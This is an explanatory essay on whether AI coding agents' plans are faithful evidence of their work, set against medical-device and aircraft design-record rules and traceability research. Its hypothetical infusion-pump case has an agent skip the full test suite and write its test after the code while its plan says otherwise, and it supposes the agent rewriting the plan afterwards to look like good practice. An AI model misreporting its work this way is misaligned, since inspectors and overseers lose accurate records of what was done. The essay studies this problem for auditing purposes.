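# Are agent-written plans faithful evidence of the process an agent actually followed?

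## What is an agent-written plan, and what would make it faithful?

An AI coding agent is a program built around a language model that changes software on a person's behalf. It reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and normally finishes with a message about the work. Many agents also write a plan, before they start or as they go. Reviewers, auditors and safety inspectors often need to know how a change came about as well as whether it works. A plan is tempting evidence because it is short, uses plain language, and sets the work out in order. Its value as evidence depends on whether it is *faithful*, but researchers use that word in several senses, and a plan can be faithful in one sense and not in another.

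### The agent, the harness and the log

A language model on its own turns input into text and cannot open a file or run a test. The *harness* (sometimes called a "scaffold") is the ordinary software that lets it act. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a harness as the external system around a model that controls, among other things, what input the model receives, which tools it may call and when the work may stop. A *tool call* is the model's request, in a format the harness can parse, for one action, such as reading a file or running a command.

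Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing instructions and the user's request. The model replies with a tool call or a message to the user. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle can repeat hundreds of times, and it ends when the model writes a message and makes no further call.

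Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, gives a worked example in its documentation. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file named auth.ts. The model issues the test command, and the harness runs it and returns three failures. The model then reads auth.ts and the matching test file, edits auth.ts and issues the test command again. All three tests pass. The model's last message is "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now."

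For questions of evidence, it is better to use "agent" only for the model at work on its task, because the model and the harness write different things. People often use the word for both together, and they have some reason to. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can change which tools are available, how much of the earlier work the model still sees and when the cycle stops, even when the model stays the same.

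The harness writes the *execution log*, an ordered record of the tool calls and their results. According to Anthropic's *Manage sessions*, Claude Code saves every message, tool use and result as a line in a file on the user's machine. It keeps the file for 30 days by default, and the user can switch the saving off, so the log may not exist when an inspector asks for it. The file also holds the agent's prose, which is not part of the execution log as defined here. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares plans, logs and reports across thousands of developer sessions, and its method relies on the fact that the agent writes its plan and report but not the log. The agent chooses which commands to run, but it cannot add a test run that never took place to the log without tampering with the file.

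### What the agent writes, and when

The plan proper is written before the work starts. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes Claude Code's "plan mode", in which the agent explores the code and writes a plan, and in most sessions the harness blocks edits to the source until the user approves. The user can also edit the plan in a text editor before approving it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a system in which a separate planning agent with read-only access writes the plan, and the main agent carries it out after approval. So the agent that did the work may not have written the plan, and a person may have changed it.

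Agents are also given plans that they did not write. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied the standing instructions that many harnesses give to agents that repair bugs: find the fault, write a test that reproduces it, patch the code, and validate the patch. The harness developers wrote this plan, and it is the same for every task. Evidence about how well agents follow it is useful, but it applies only by analogy to plans that agents write themselves.

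Some agents keep a task list while they work. Codex has a built-in tool for this, update_plan. Claude Code has tools with which the agent creates a task, marks it in progress, marks it completed, or deletes it if it no longer seems needed. The final list can therefore differ a good deal from the first. The agent writes the list, but the harness logs each update as a tool call. Such an entry shows that the agent *marked* "run the tests" as completed, while a different entry would have to show whether the tests ran. Newer models may leave no list at all, because Anthropic now supplies the Claude Code tools by default only to its older models. Its stated reason is that newer ones keep track of multi-step work without writing it down.

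Agents also state their next few steps, usually in a sentence or two between tool calls. A copy of OpenAI's Codex prompt published by TechDevNotes gives examples such as "Next, I'll patch the config and update the related tests." The same prompt tells the agent to announce any change of plan in its next update or in the final recap. These statements often aren't fragments of the plan, even though they look like it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that a task list typically comes early and follows the user's request, while prose plans come later, once the agent has read the code, and follow the code. In the 535 sessions that had both, agreement between the two was only 0.275, where 1 is full agreement. Anyone who asks whether an agent followed "its plan" therefore has to decide which text that means.

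The *closing report* comes last. It is the agent's final message, describing what it did and what resulted. A run almost always produces one, because the cycle ends when the agent sends a message without a tool call, but a run that hits a limit on cost or length can stop without it. An agent may never write a plan. OpenAI even advises developers using its Codex models to remove instructions that ask for an upfront plan, because these can make the model stop before the work is finished.

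### Three senses of faithfulness

The standard definition of faithfulness comes from research on explaining language models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can be either one without the other. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. Nobody can observe the reasoning process directly, so researchers use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

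Plans add a complication because they are written before the work they are supposed to match. A plan can relate to that work in at least three distinct ways.

*Correspondence* means that the steps in the plan match the steps in the execution log. This definition leaves open whether order matters and whether unplanned steps count against correspondence. Liu and colleagues check whether every phase of the plan occurs, whether the phases first occur in the planned order, and whether the agent did anything outside the plan. Under a looser definition, each planned step only has to occur in its turn, and unplanned steps are a matter of completeness.

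*Causal faithfulness* means that the plan shaped the actions, so that a different plan would have led to different actions. Correspondence between plan and actions cannot establish this. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for the reasoning that models write before an answer, tests whether the reasoning and answer are consistent, and separately whether the model's stance changes when the reasoning is replaced with an altered version. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), about models that drive robots, also notes that a model can produce a consistent trace while computing its action by a route that bypasses the trace, which is then a rationalisation after the fact. That paper treats consistency as *necessary* for causal faithfulness, but it uses a stricter definition, which requires the action to be computed through the stated steps. Under the looser definition above, a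 plan can influence the actions without matching them.

A plan might not steer the agent that wrote it, because nothing in an ordinary harness executes the plan. The plan is only part of the prompt, and the model may or may not take it into account. Liu and colleagues call such plans advisory, and suggest that their influence may fade as the prompt fills up with file contents and error messages. In a long session, the plan's text may also be lost. Claude Code, for example, makes room by replacing older messages with a summary, and Anthropic cautions that specific instructions from early in the conversation can get lost.

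*Completeness* means that the plan, together with its recorded revisions, omits nothing that mattered to the result. *Why Not?* (2026), which is about explaining why an automatic mission planner left something out of a schedule, treats completeness and the truth of each stated reason as separate requirements. In that setting, a solver can check completeness by testing whether the stated reasons are enough to rule the option out. Software work has no such solver, so reviewers have to judge what mattered, and two competent reviewers could disagree.

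The auth.ts repair shows how these can differ. Suppose the agent had first written a plan to run the tests, read the two files, fix auth.ts, and run the tests again.

- The log might contain exactly those steps in that order, although the agent would have taken them anyway, and it might also contain an unplanned change to a shared settings file without which the tests would still fail. That is correspondence without causal faithfulness or completeness.
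- Or the plan sends the agent to auth.ts, where it discovers that the fault is in a library that auth.ts uses. It repairs the library and never amends the plan. A plan that started elsewhere would have led elsewhere, so the plan did shape the work, but the planned edit never happened and the edit that mattered is not in the plan.
- Or the plan is far too long. It lists auth.ts, the library, the settings file, a database change and new documentation. The agent edits the first two and stops, as it would have done with no plan. Nothing that mattered is missing, yet much of the plan never took place and it influenced nothing.

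Whether a plan is faithful is a separate question from whether it is good. An agent can follow a bad plan exactly, and Liu and colleagues found that a poor plan hurt performance more than having no plan. An agent can also drop a planned step for a good reason. Faithfulness doesn't determine whether the result is correct either, since an agent can depart from its plan and still produce working code, or follow it and fail. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates what an agent writes from the *outcome*, the state of the world at the end. An agent may write "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

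### A dose limit for an infusion pump

An infusion pump delivers a drug or other fluid into a patient's body at a controlled rate. Suppose its manufacturer asks an agent to add a dose limit, so that the pump refuses any dose above a set maximum. The manufacturer keeps a written requirement for the limit, linked to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. The agent writes a five-step plan and starts work, and the harness logs the agent's actions.

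| | Plan | Execution log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the dosing module | Read the dosing module |
| 2 | Write a failing test | Added the limit |
| 3 | Add the limit | Wrote the test |
| 4 | Run the full test suite | Ran only the new test |
| 5 | Update the link to the requirement | Updated the link to the requirement |

The most obvious false belief an inspector would form from the plan alone is that the full test suite ran after the change. Developers run all the tests because a change can do its own job and still break something else, such as an alarm or a unit conversion. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, checks for such breakage, so a repair passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the existing ones. The pump session produced test evidence only about the new limit.

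The inspector would also believe that the test came first and failed. The order matters because failing on the old code and passing on the new code shows that a test can detect a missing limit. This agent wrote and ran its test only after the limit was in place, so the log contains a pass and no failure. If the test mistakenly tries a dose well below the maximum, for example, it would have passed with or without the limit.

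The plan is accurate about the link, which the agent did update. But an inspector who follows the link from the requirement to the test will still hold both false beliefs and will think the test is stronger evidence than it is.

The agent need not have written anything untrue. The plan was a sensible statement of intention when the agent wrote it, and the limit may work perfectly. The error comes when somebody files the plan as a record of the work. Even a careful inspector then has no way to notice the error, because the plan's five lines are the same whether the agent carried out all of it or only part of it.

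## What must makers of regulated software record about its design, and how does an agent's plan compare?

Makers of medical devices and aircraft software also write plans before they start. Their regulators require these plans, along with separate records showing that the work followed them. An agent's plan looks so similar to the required plans that a manufacturer might be tempted to file it as one of those records.

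### The design history file and its successor

In 1990 the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to set rules for how manufacturers design medical devices, as well as how they build them. Tartal's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a set of FDA training slides, cites an estimate that adequate design controls might have prevented 44% of voluntary recalls between October 1983 and September 1989.

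The rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Design controls* (2014) took effect in 1997 as section 820.30 of Title 21. A manufacturer had to write a plan that described the design activities and assigned responsibility for them, and had to review, update and approve that plan as the design evolved. It also had to document the design inputs (what the device must do) and the design outputs (the resulting specifications, drawings or code). A designated person had to approve both, with a signature and a date. The manufacturer had to verify that the outputs met the inputs and validate that the device met its users' needs. It had to record the results of both checks, identifying the design, the method, the date and the people who did the work.

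The manufacturer collected these records in a *design history file* to demonstrate that the design "was developed in accordance with the approved design plan" and the regulation. The plan described only what should have happened, so an inspector needed the other records to learn what the manufacturer had actually done.

On 2 February 2026 the FDA replaced these rules with the Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR). Section 820.30 is now empty and marked "reserved" in the eCFR, the continuously updated online federal code (*Quality Management System Regulation*, 2024). Section 820.10(c) instead requires makers of class II and class III devices, and of class I devices automated with software, to follow clause 7.3 of ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers. The QMSR drops the term "design history file" in favour of its equivalent, the *design and development file* of clause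 7.3.10. The FDA treats the two files as consistent in *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), which sets out the new rule. The new file must contain or reference all the records needed to establish compliance with the design requirements, including the plan.

Some details did change. Tartal notes that planning under clause 7.3 must cover traceability, which the old section 820.30 never mentioned. The old section also required each design review to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. FDA acknowledges that the new rule does not explicitly require this. FDA still calls independent review an important contribution, but manufacturers may choose who takes part. FDA inspectors can now read internal audit reports, which the old regulation exempted.

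The new rule's definitions may be its most useful part for assessing agents' plans. FDA confirms that ISO 13485 clearly distinguishes documents from records. The QMSR also adopts the definitions of a companion standard, ISO 9000, which defines a record as a document that states results achieved or provides evidence of activities performed. An agent's plan is a document, but it provides evidence only of planning, not of anything the agent did afterward.

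### Tracing one requirement

Device software has its own standard, IEC 62304, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It covers development and maintenance but not validation or final release of the device (IEC, 2006). The current version is the 2006 text, amended in 2015. A second edition is in preparation, but the Johner Institute, a consultancy, wrote in July 2026 that it might not appear until 2029.

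According to *Medical Device Software Traceability*, by Mc Caffery, Casey and colleagues, the 2006 text requires the development plan to address traceability between system requirements, software requirements, system tests and risk control measures. Separately, it requires makers to trace each hazardous situation to the software item involved, then to the specific cause, the control measure and the check that the measure works. FDA guidance on software validation extends tracing to design and code.

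A *traceability matrix* is a table of these links. The one below is for an invented version of the infusion pump, with a maximum dose of 10 ml.

| Requirement | Design | Code | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: refuse any dose above the maximum | Compare the dose with the maximum before starting the motor | Dosing module, version 3.2 | Request 10.1 ml | Refused; version 3.2, signed and dated |
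| R2: sound an alarm after a refusal | Send a refusal signal to the alarm | Alarm module, version 3.2 | None | None |
| None | None | Changed default in a shared settings file | None | None |

An inspector traces forwards by starting with a requirement and moving right. R1 leads to a design decision, the code that implements it, a test just above the limit and a result for the version on sale. The trace from R2 stops at the code, so there is no evidence that the alarm sounds. The inspector traces backwards by starting with a result or a piece of code and asking which requirement it serves. The changed default serves no recorded requirement, so either a developer added something nobody asked for, or somebody needed it and never wrote the requirement down.

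A manufacturer that builds the matrix only from its list of requirements will never produce the third row. To find it, the inspector has to start from the list of code changes and look for each one in the matrix.

The inspector also has to read the items at both ends of a link, because the row for R1 could show a pass even if the test never tried a dose above the maximum. Links in real projects can also be missing or wrong, and Mc Caffery and colleagues found little guidance to help companies implement traceability well.

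### Approvals and changes

A matrix is useful only if readers know which versions it describes. Manufacturers therefore fix a *baseline*, an approved set of requirements, designs and code against which they measure later changes. *Change control* is the procedure for changing the baseline. Tartal explains that clause 7.3.9 requires the manufacturer to identify a change, review it, verify or validate it as appropriate, and approve it, all before putting it into effect.

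Tartal's slides give the example of a device that has to be "portable". The team first writes the weight as 3 lb ± 1 kg, notices the mixed units and records a corrected input of 3 lb ± 1 lb. A review then identifies new users, including lifeguards and the Coast Guard, so the device must also fit in a standard emergency bag. Later it has to fit in a life vest pocket, and the team verifies and validates it again. A reader of the file can see why the final specification differs from the first.

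The FDA interprets "approved" in ISO 13485 to mean signed and dated, and it accepts electronic signatures. IEC 62304 adds an audit trail that an inspector can use to trace each change request, problem report and approval. The FDA's separate rules on electronic records (21 CFR Part 11) use "audit trail" to mean a computer-generated, time-stamped log of who created, changed or deleted a record. They also require that changes not obscure what the record contained before.

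### Aircraft software

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. Aviation authorities accept it as a means of showing compliance. Mc Caffery and colleagues list its predecessor, DO-178B, among the safety standards in which traceability is important. DO-178C grades software by the harm a failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no safety effect), and sets more objectives for the more dangerous levels.

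Tracing has to work in both directions. At the stricter levels, developers trace from system requirements to high-level software requirements, then to low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and finally to source code. They also link requirements to test cases, and test cases to procedures and results.

The applicant also writes five plans, covering certification, development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. Quality assurance staff, who must be independent of the developers, audit the work against the plans as it proceeds, and the certification authority can hold its own reviews. At the end, the applicant submits an accomplishment summary, which shows how the finished work complies with the certification plan and any departures from the plan. For the most critical software, someone other than the author, or a suitable tool, must do much of the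 verification.

An agent's session has rough counterparts to the plan and the accomplishment summary, but ordinarily nobody does the job of the quality assurance staff.

### An agent's plan beside the design record

| | Regulated design record | Agent's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Named people with assigned responsibilities | A model, perhaps with a user's edits mixed in |
| Time of writing | Before the work, with dated updates | Before or during the work, as its place in the session file shows |
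| Approval | Signature and date | Sometimes a user's approval in plan mode, often none |
| Revision history | Review and approval before each controlled change | Logged updates to a task list; a prose plan may stay as first written |
| Links to results | From each requirement to a test and its dated result | None |
| Independent reviewer | Compulsory for critical aircraft software; the manufacturer's choice under the QMSR | Usually only the user who set the task |
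| Someone to question later | The people who did and signed the work | The user who approved the plan |

The two plans also differ in scale. A design plan covers stages, reviews and responsibilities, often over months. The agent's five lines about the dose limit cover one short session, and section 820.30 never required a human programmer to file a to-do list like that. A manufacturer can therefore leave the agent's plan out of the file. It has a problem if it includes the plan but leaves out something the rules do require, such as the test results.

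If the plan appears in the session file before the first edit, that is better evidence that it preceded the work than a date typed at the top of a page. The manufacturer could also make plan-mode approval a proper approval without much effort by tying it to a named person with the authority to give it, but that signature would cover only the intended work. The old rule also required a signature on the design output before release, which a plan cannot supply.

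FDA does not expect manufacturers to record every change proposed very early in design, so an agent that tries three approaches and drops two before the inputs are approved may leave no record of them without breaking a rule. After that approval, the manufacturer has to document design changes. If the infusion pump is already on sale, the dose limit is such a change. When the agent ran only the new test, it departed from its own plan. That does not concern FDA, but it would matter if the agent also departed from the manufacturer's verification plan, as it may have.

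The most serious gap is that the plan doesn't link to results. "Run the full test suite" doesn't identify a particular run, so an inspector has no result to check. The manufacturer could fix this by linking each planned step to the matching entry in the execution log, provided it keeps the log and protects it from alteration. Claude Code's default retention period of 30 days would be far too short. FDA expects a manufacturer that stores records away from the inspected site to produce them within a working day or two.

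A person who can answer questions is harder to replace. An inspector can ask an engineer why the dose check comes before the motor starts. The engineer may misremember, but was present for the work and is accountable for the signature. A user can reopen a saved session and ask the agent the same question, but the agent will write a new explanation from the saved text, and the inspector then has to determine whether that explanation is faithful. The user who approved the plan can explain the approval, but may know nothing about choices the agent made afterwards.

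### What regulators have done about AI-written records

The QMSR's own text has no provision on records written by AI. The closest regulatory action concerns drugs. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, describes a Michigan company that had used AI agents to create drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records. The FDA found that the company had violated the drug manufacturing rules by failing to review these documents for accuracy and compliance. It did not object to the use of AI as such.

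The company had also distributed products without first validating its manufacturing process. It told inspectors it hadn't known validation was required because the AI agent never mentioned it. FDA replied that if the company resumes production and uses AI for such work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any AI output or recommendation.

This is a limited precedent for agents' plans. The AI finding was one problem among many, as inspectors also found insects and filth in the plant and products that had been released without microbiological testing. The AI-written papers were also mostly instructions. A master production record sets out how to make a batch, and a separate batch record shows how workers made it. The FDA did not have to decide whether an AI-written account of finished work is good evidence.

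Lawyers have read the letter more broadly. Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) treats it as a sign that the agency now looks at how companies use AI in manufacturing and quality work, whereas earlier letters concerned whether AI products were themselves medical devices. Hogan Lovells' *Navigating automation, robotics, AI, and data in a QMSR-driven manufacturing world* acknowledges that the letter does not directly apply to device makers but expects the same reasoning to extend to them. It advises documenting when people accept, reject or override an AI's output. This advice is a law firm's opinion, not FDA policy, though it fits the letter's requirement for human review.

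### When agents write the audit file

A manufacturer could go further and have agents write the whole file. *Agile V* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) describes a workflow in which separate agents write the requirements, code, tests and compliance documents. An engineer approves the requirements before coding and the result before release. The agent that designs the tests sees the requirements but not the code, so that it tests for what the software should do.

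Koch and Wellbrock tried this on one project, a Python program of about 500 lines for running hardware tests with a logic analyser, an instrument that captures electronic signals. The agents made two passes, and the engineer wrote six prompts in each. The project ended with 8 requirements, 54 passing tests and six kinds of audit document, including a traceability matrix, a risk register and an explanation of design decisions. Each pass cost about $600. A costing model estimated $15,600 for a conventional team, but no such team did the work to test that estimate.

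The checking seems to have been more than a formality. In the second pass, which reworked the code and widened the tests, the checking agent reported ten problems, six of them major, and the coding agent fixed all the major ones. Keeping the agents apart may have helped, but Koch and Wellbrock did not compare this setup with one where the agents weren't separated. They also did not plant faults in the code to see whether the 54 tests would catch them.

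Koch and Wellbrock judged the audit file by whether the six kinds of document were present and complete, which doesn't show whether the documents matched what the agents had done. They also designed the workflow they were evaluating, and no outside auditor had validated their claim that it fits the clauses of the quality standards.

The explanation of design decisions calls for the most caution. The agent that writes it belongs to the checking phase, which withholds the coding agent's working context from its agents to keep them independent. If this restriction also applies to the agent writing the explanation, that agent has to infer the reasons for choices from the finished files. The engineer is the only person an auditor could question, and Koch and Wellbrock estimate that the engineer made about 10% of the architecture decisions.

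The project does show that agents can produce a complete-looking audit file for a small, well-defined program at very little cost. Such a file used to take days of effort, so its existence is now weaker evidence that anyone examined the work. Koch and Wellbrock offer the session logs alongside the traceability matrix, and because there are only eight requirements, an outside auditor could check the matrix against the logs fairly quickly.

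## Were such records written as the work was done, and does it matter?

Human engineers were producing trace records that didn't deserve much trust long before agents could write an audit file. The rules are based on the assumption that manufacturers link requirements, code and tests as they work. But many teams seem to fill in the links near the end, and researchers who checked the resulting records found serious gaps.

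### What researchers found in real trace records

Mäder, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, evaluated the trace information in ten submissions that manufacturers had prepared for FDA review. They found nine widespread problems, which affected reviewers' ability to judge a product's safety in good time. All ten manufacturers had made some attempt to follow the FDA's guidance, according to Cleland-Huang, Rayadurgam and colleagues (2015), in *Software and Systems Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, the report of a week-long seminar of researchers and practitioners. Almost all the submissions had serious defects anyway. The infusion pump can illustrate the main kinds:

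- *Missing paths.* The file has no links at all between two kinds of item. It might list an overdose as a hazard, for example, but never link any hazard to a test.
- *Missing links.* The path exists, but an individual item has a gap, like the alarm requirement that had no test.
- *Redundant links.* The dose limit links to the same code twice, once directly and once through the design, and a reader can't tell whether the second route adds anything.
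- *Wrong granularity.* The dose limit links to the whole dosing module, although only a few lines of it compare the dose with the maximum.

These defects made it very difficult to understand why a particular link was there.

Ten submissions is a small sample, and Rempel (2016), in *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability*, points out that the researchers assessed them by hand, without a procedure that others could repeat. *Mind the Gap* (2014), by Rempel, Mäder and two colleagues, was more systematic. It compared the trace records of seven software projects from the car, aircraft, medical and space industries with four guidelines, one for each industry (DO-178B for aircraft). Cleland-Huang and colleagues summarise the results as showing problems similar to those in the FDA submissions. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Mäder and Cleland-Huang worked on both, but they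 suggest that the problems aren't limited to medical devices.

A missing link doesn't show when the other links were made, and the evidence on timing is mostly what practitioners say. Cleland-Huang told the seminar that practitioners she had talked to said they often add tracing as an afterthought, mainly for compliance. Rempel likewise describes current practice as ad hoc and often an afterthought. *3 Reasons to Build Your Traceability Matrix in Real Time* (2012), a device-industry trade article in MD+DI, describes teams updating a spreadsheet by hand near the end of development, as they prepare for release. The practice is well attested, but its extent is unclear because none of these sources counts how many links teams create in bulk just before certification.

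Whether late links matter depends on what the inspector wants from them. Cleland-Huang and colleagues give two reasons why guidelines ask for tracing: it directly shows that the developers explored specific hazards and dealt with them, and it is an indirect sign that they followed good practice throughout. Links made the week before submission can still serve the first purpose if they are accurate, because the inspector can follow one from the dose limit to its test and read both. But they are almost no evidence of good practice, because a careless team could have produced the same links.

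### Why teams leave tracing until late

In *Why don't we trace?*, Ruiz, Hu and Dalpiaz (2023) surveyed 55 software practitioners and interviewed 14, eight of whom had also taken the survey. Of those who answered each question, 86% agreed that tracing was highly important and 80% agreed that cost was the main obstacle to doing it better, but only 37% thought that the costs outweighed the benefits.

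The interviews suggest why. A product owner at a small retail software company said that the people who benefit from the links are mostly not the people who do the work of creating them. A project manager in the car industry said that no manager would blame a team at first for skipping the links, although a safety assessment might expose the omission later. That gives a team a reason to add the missing links shortly before the assessment. Another product owner, at a small financial company, said that planned features were easier to trace to their origin, while improvised fixes got "zero traceability". A plan is also least likely to mention improvised fixes, so an inspector may find them in neither the plan nor the links.

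Ruiz and colleagues recruited 55 people, mainly through LinkedIn, Reddit and email, and only 20 of them worked on safety-critical systems. The researchers found no significant difference in reported obstacles between those 20 and the rest, but they could easily have missed one with a sample of this size.

Part of the burden is time. Rempel cites a 2005 study by Heindl and Biffl in which linking a requirement to individual methods (small units of code that each do one job) took 45 minutes on average, while linking it to classes, the larger units that contain methods, took 10. A team in a hurry will prefer the coarser links, which may explain part of the granularity problem in the FDA submissions.

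Cleland-Huang also blames the certifiers, who in her account ask for links between almost every pair of document types and give weak reasons for each. They then tend to accept less than they asked for, so developers learn that a partial set is enough. She favours methods that create links as a by-product of work, for instance by requiring developers to tag each work request with the associated code. Links made that way also give some evidence of when the work happened, unlike a spreadsheet filled in at the end.

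Teams that put off tracing may be unable to recover the links later. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022) describes researchers who needed links between a company's development documents for a different investigation. The links were mostly missing and usually impossible to reconstruct, and the investigation failed. *Understanding the Challenges of Deploying Live-Traceability Solutions* (2023) reports that in many safety-critical fields an automatic tool must find nearly every true link, which the language models of the time couldn't do consistently. Today's models are far more capable and may well do better, but even a perfect tool would only recover which test belongs to which requirement, not when someone wrote the test.

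### The case for tidying

In a well-known paper, *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It*, Parnas and Clements (1986) defend documents that look more orderly than the work behind them. They argue that nobody has ever derived a software design without error from a statement of requirements, and that probably nobody ever will, but that the documents should still read as if somebody had.

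They give seven reasons why the real process is never rational. Customers don't know exactly what they want. Designers learn many of the details only while building, and some of what they learn forces them to backtrack. Outside events change the project and overturn earlier decisions. Even with all the facts, people can't keep so many in view at once, and they make mistakes. Designers also bring favourite ideas from earlier projects or classes, and employers encourage them to reuse existing software because it saves money. A pump team might pick an alarm module that the requirements alone wouldn't lead to, because the company already had it.

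Parnas and Clements think that pretending to follow an ideal process is worthwhile during the project. Designers can use the ideal process to decide what to do next, and trying to follow it brings them closer to it, since looking for facts before coding reduces backtracking. When several projects share one process, people and ideas can move between them more easily. Managers can measure progress against it, and outsiders can review the work without first learning how the team operates.

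The faking is laborious. The team writes its documents in the ideal order, starting with the requirements, then the division into modules, the design of each module, and finally the code. If a fact is missing, the team notes this where the fact belongs and carries on, expecting a change. If somebody finds an error in a document, the team corrects that document and every later one that depended on it. After release, the team must also rewrite any document that a change has invalidated "to look as if the change had been the original design".

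Parnas and Clements don't support writing everything at the end, as a team would if it built its trace matrix the week before submission. They don't consider a decision made until it is in the documents. They also complain about documentation written when a project is nearly complete, because by then the writers take the major decisions for granted and record the small details they are afraid of forgetting.

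"A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It" compares its method with mathematics. A first proof often comes from a tortured search, and mathematicians publish a later, simpler one because readers care whether the theorem is true, not how anyone found the proof. Readers of software documents similarly want to understand the program.

Parnas and Clements depart from the ideal in one respect. They record every design alternative they rejected, along with their reasons for considering and rejecting it. The pump team, for example, might have considered checking the dose on the screen where a nurse types it, because the warning would come sooner. It might then have rejected the idea because the pump can also receive doses over the hospital network. A maintainer who has the same idea five years later needs to know why the team rejected it, and the finished code is unlikely to show the reason.

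Their evidence that this works is one case, the requirements document for the software of the A-7E, a US Navy aircraft. Years after the software went into service, testers still used the document extensively to choose their tests, and maintainers used it to describe what a change could and couldn't alter. That is encouraging, but the document came from the Naval Research Laboratory, where both of them worked, and they don't compare it with a similar project that documented its work differently.

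### Are plans tidy only in hindsight?

Parnas and Clements tidy their documents on purpose, but in *Plans and Situated Actions*, a 1985 Xerox PARC report, Suchman suggests that any use of a plan involves some tidying. She thinks a plan is like a map, whereas AI researchers of the time treated it as a model whose parts match the parts of a person's actions. A map can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can look at the terrain too. Similarly, a plan depends on somebody working out what each step means in the circumstances. For example, "Run the full test suite" doesn't specify what to do when half the tests need a physical pump that nobody has.

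People use plans both to look ahead and to reconstruct what they did. According to Suchman, a person makes the plan correspond to their actions when they use it, and nobody can recover that correspondence from the plan alone.

She also describes an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which students found meaning in random answers. They put yes-or-no questions about their personal problems to a counsellor in another room, who answered at random, and they took the answers as advice. When an answer contradicted an earlier one, they decided that the counsellor had learned more and changed his mind, or they reinterpreted what he had said before. The experiment was about making sense of another person's answers, so it doesn't show that people misremember their own plans. But someone who reads a plan beside a log could make a similar mistake and see a purpose that isn't there because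 they expect one.

In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) replied to Suchman and others with similar views. They defended the theory that intelligent systems work by storing and manipulating symbols, including representations of the outside world that the systems can use to plan. They took their opponents to be saying that planning and representation are irrelevant to everyday activity, and answered that symbolic programs already performed well in complex environments under time pressure. They added that the programs usually offered as counterexamples were thoroughly symbolic too.

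That answer is stronger against anyone who denies that plans guide action than it is against Suchman. In *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*, Suchman (1993) treats plans as products of action and resources for it, and objects only to the idea that they control it. *Situated cognition*, a later assessment of the debate, holds that Vera and Simon rebutted many of their opponents' claims but overlooked one important reading of the argument. Clancey (1993), in a reply also titled *Situated Action*, objects instead that structures and processes in the brain aren't the same kind of thing as the symbols people write down. If he is right, even a person who acts on an inner plan might write down a plan that doesn't match it well.

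The two camps disagree about how minds work, but both give an inspector who has a plan and no log reason to want a separate record of the actions. Vera and Simon accept that people frequently act without planning, that plans can adapt to what people perceive along the way, and that a person's inner picture of a scene is highly incomplete and may be wrong. So even a plan that guided the work throughout may be a poor account of it.

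### What a tidied document can support

Suppose the pump team follows Parnas and Clements exactly. A maintainer can learn from the design document how the dose check works, why it comes before the motor starts, and why the team didn't put it on the screen. If the document is wrong about how the check works, the maintainer can discover the error by reading the code. Trace links are useful in the same way, no matter when they were made. Ruiz and colleagues cite an experiment by Mäder and Egyed in which more than 50 people carried out maintenance tasks, and a simple tool for following links improved their performance and the quality of their work.

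The comparison with mathematics doesn't hold for an inspector who wants to know what happened. Readers can check a theorem from its published proof alone, so the history of its discovery doesn't matter. But if a document says that a developer wrote the test before the code, or that two engineers reviewed the design in March, readers can't check either claim from the document itself. If one team wrote the test first and watched it fail, and another added the test afterwards, their files could be identical once both teams had tidied their documents.

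The inspector can make up for some of this. To check that the test detects a missing limit, a developer can remove the limit from a copy of the code and run the test again. If it fails, that shows the test works, but not that it was written first. A review is harder to replace, because holding a new one doesn't show that the original took place, or that anyone acted on its findings before patients used the pump.

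Parnas and Clements never offered their documents as proof of such things. They leave testing and review out of their description of the ideal process but stress that they do both in practice. The conflict with regulation arises only if a team destroys the older versions. Change control and the FDA's rules on electronic records preserve a document's earlier contents, so a manufacturer can keep a clean, current design description for maintainers and its version history for inspectors.

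### When an agent rewrites its plan

In the dose-limit session, the agent departed from its plan by writing the test after adding the limit and never running the full suite. If it rewrote the plan before finishing, it could do so in two ways.

The agent could rewrite the plan to match what happened. The new version would then put the limit before the test and list a single test run. It would match the execution log perfectly, but only because the agent wrote it after doing the work. It may also be more complete, if the agent adds a settings change that it hadn't foreseen. But the rewrite would remove the evidence that the agent had intended to run every test and didn't. An inspector with the original plan and the log would have noticed the difference and asked about it.

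The agent could instead rewrite the plan to match what should have happened, with the test first and the full suite at the end. This is closer to what Parnas and Clements do with a design, but it gives a false account of the session. It is also the more dangerous rewrite, because it looks exactly like the plan of an agent that followed good practice.

Neither version can be causally faithful, since text written after the last edit didn't shape any of the edits. Under the definition used so far, such text is a second closing report labelled "plan" rather than a plan, and it should get the same checks as the first.

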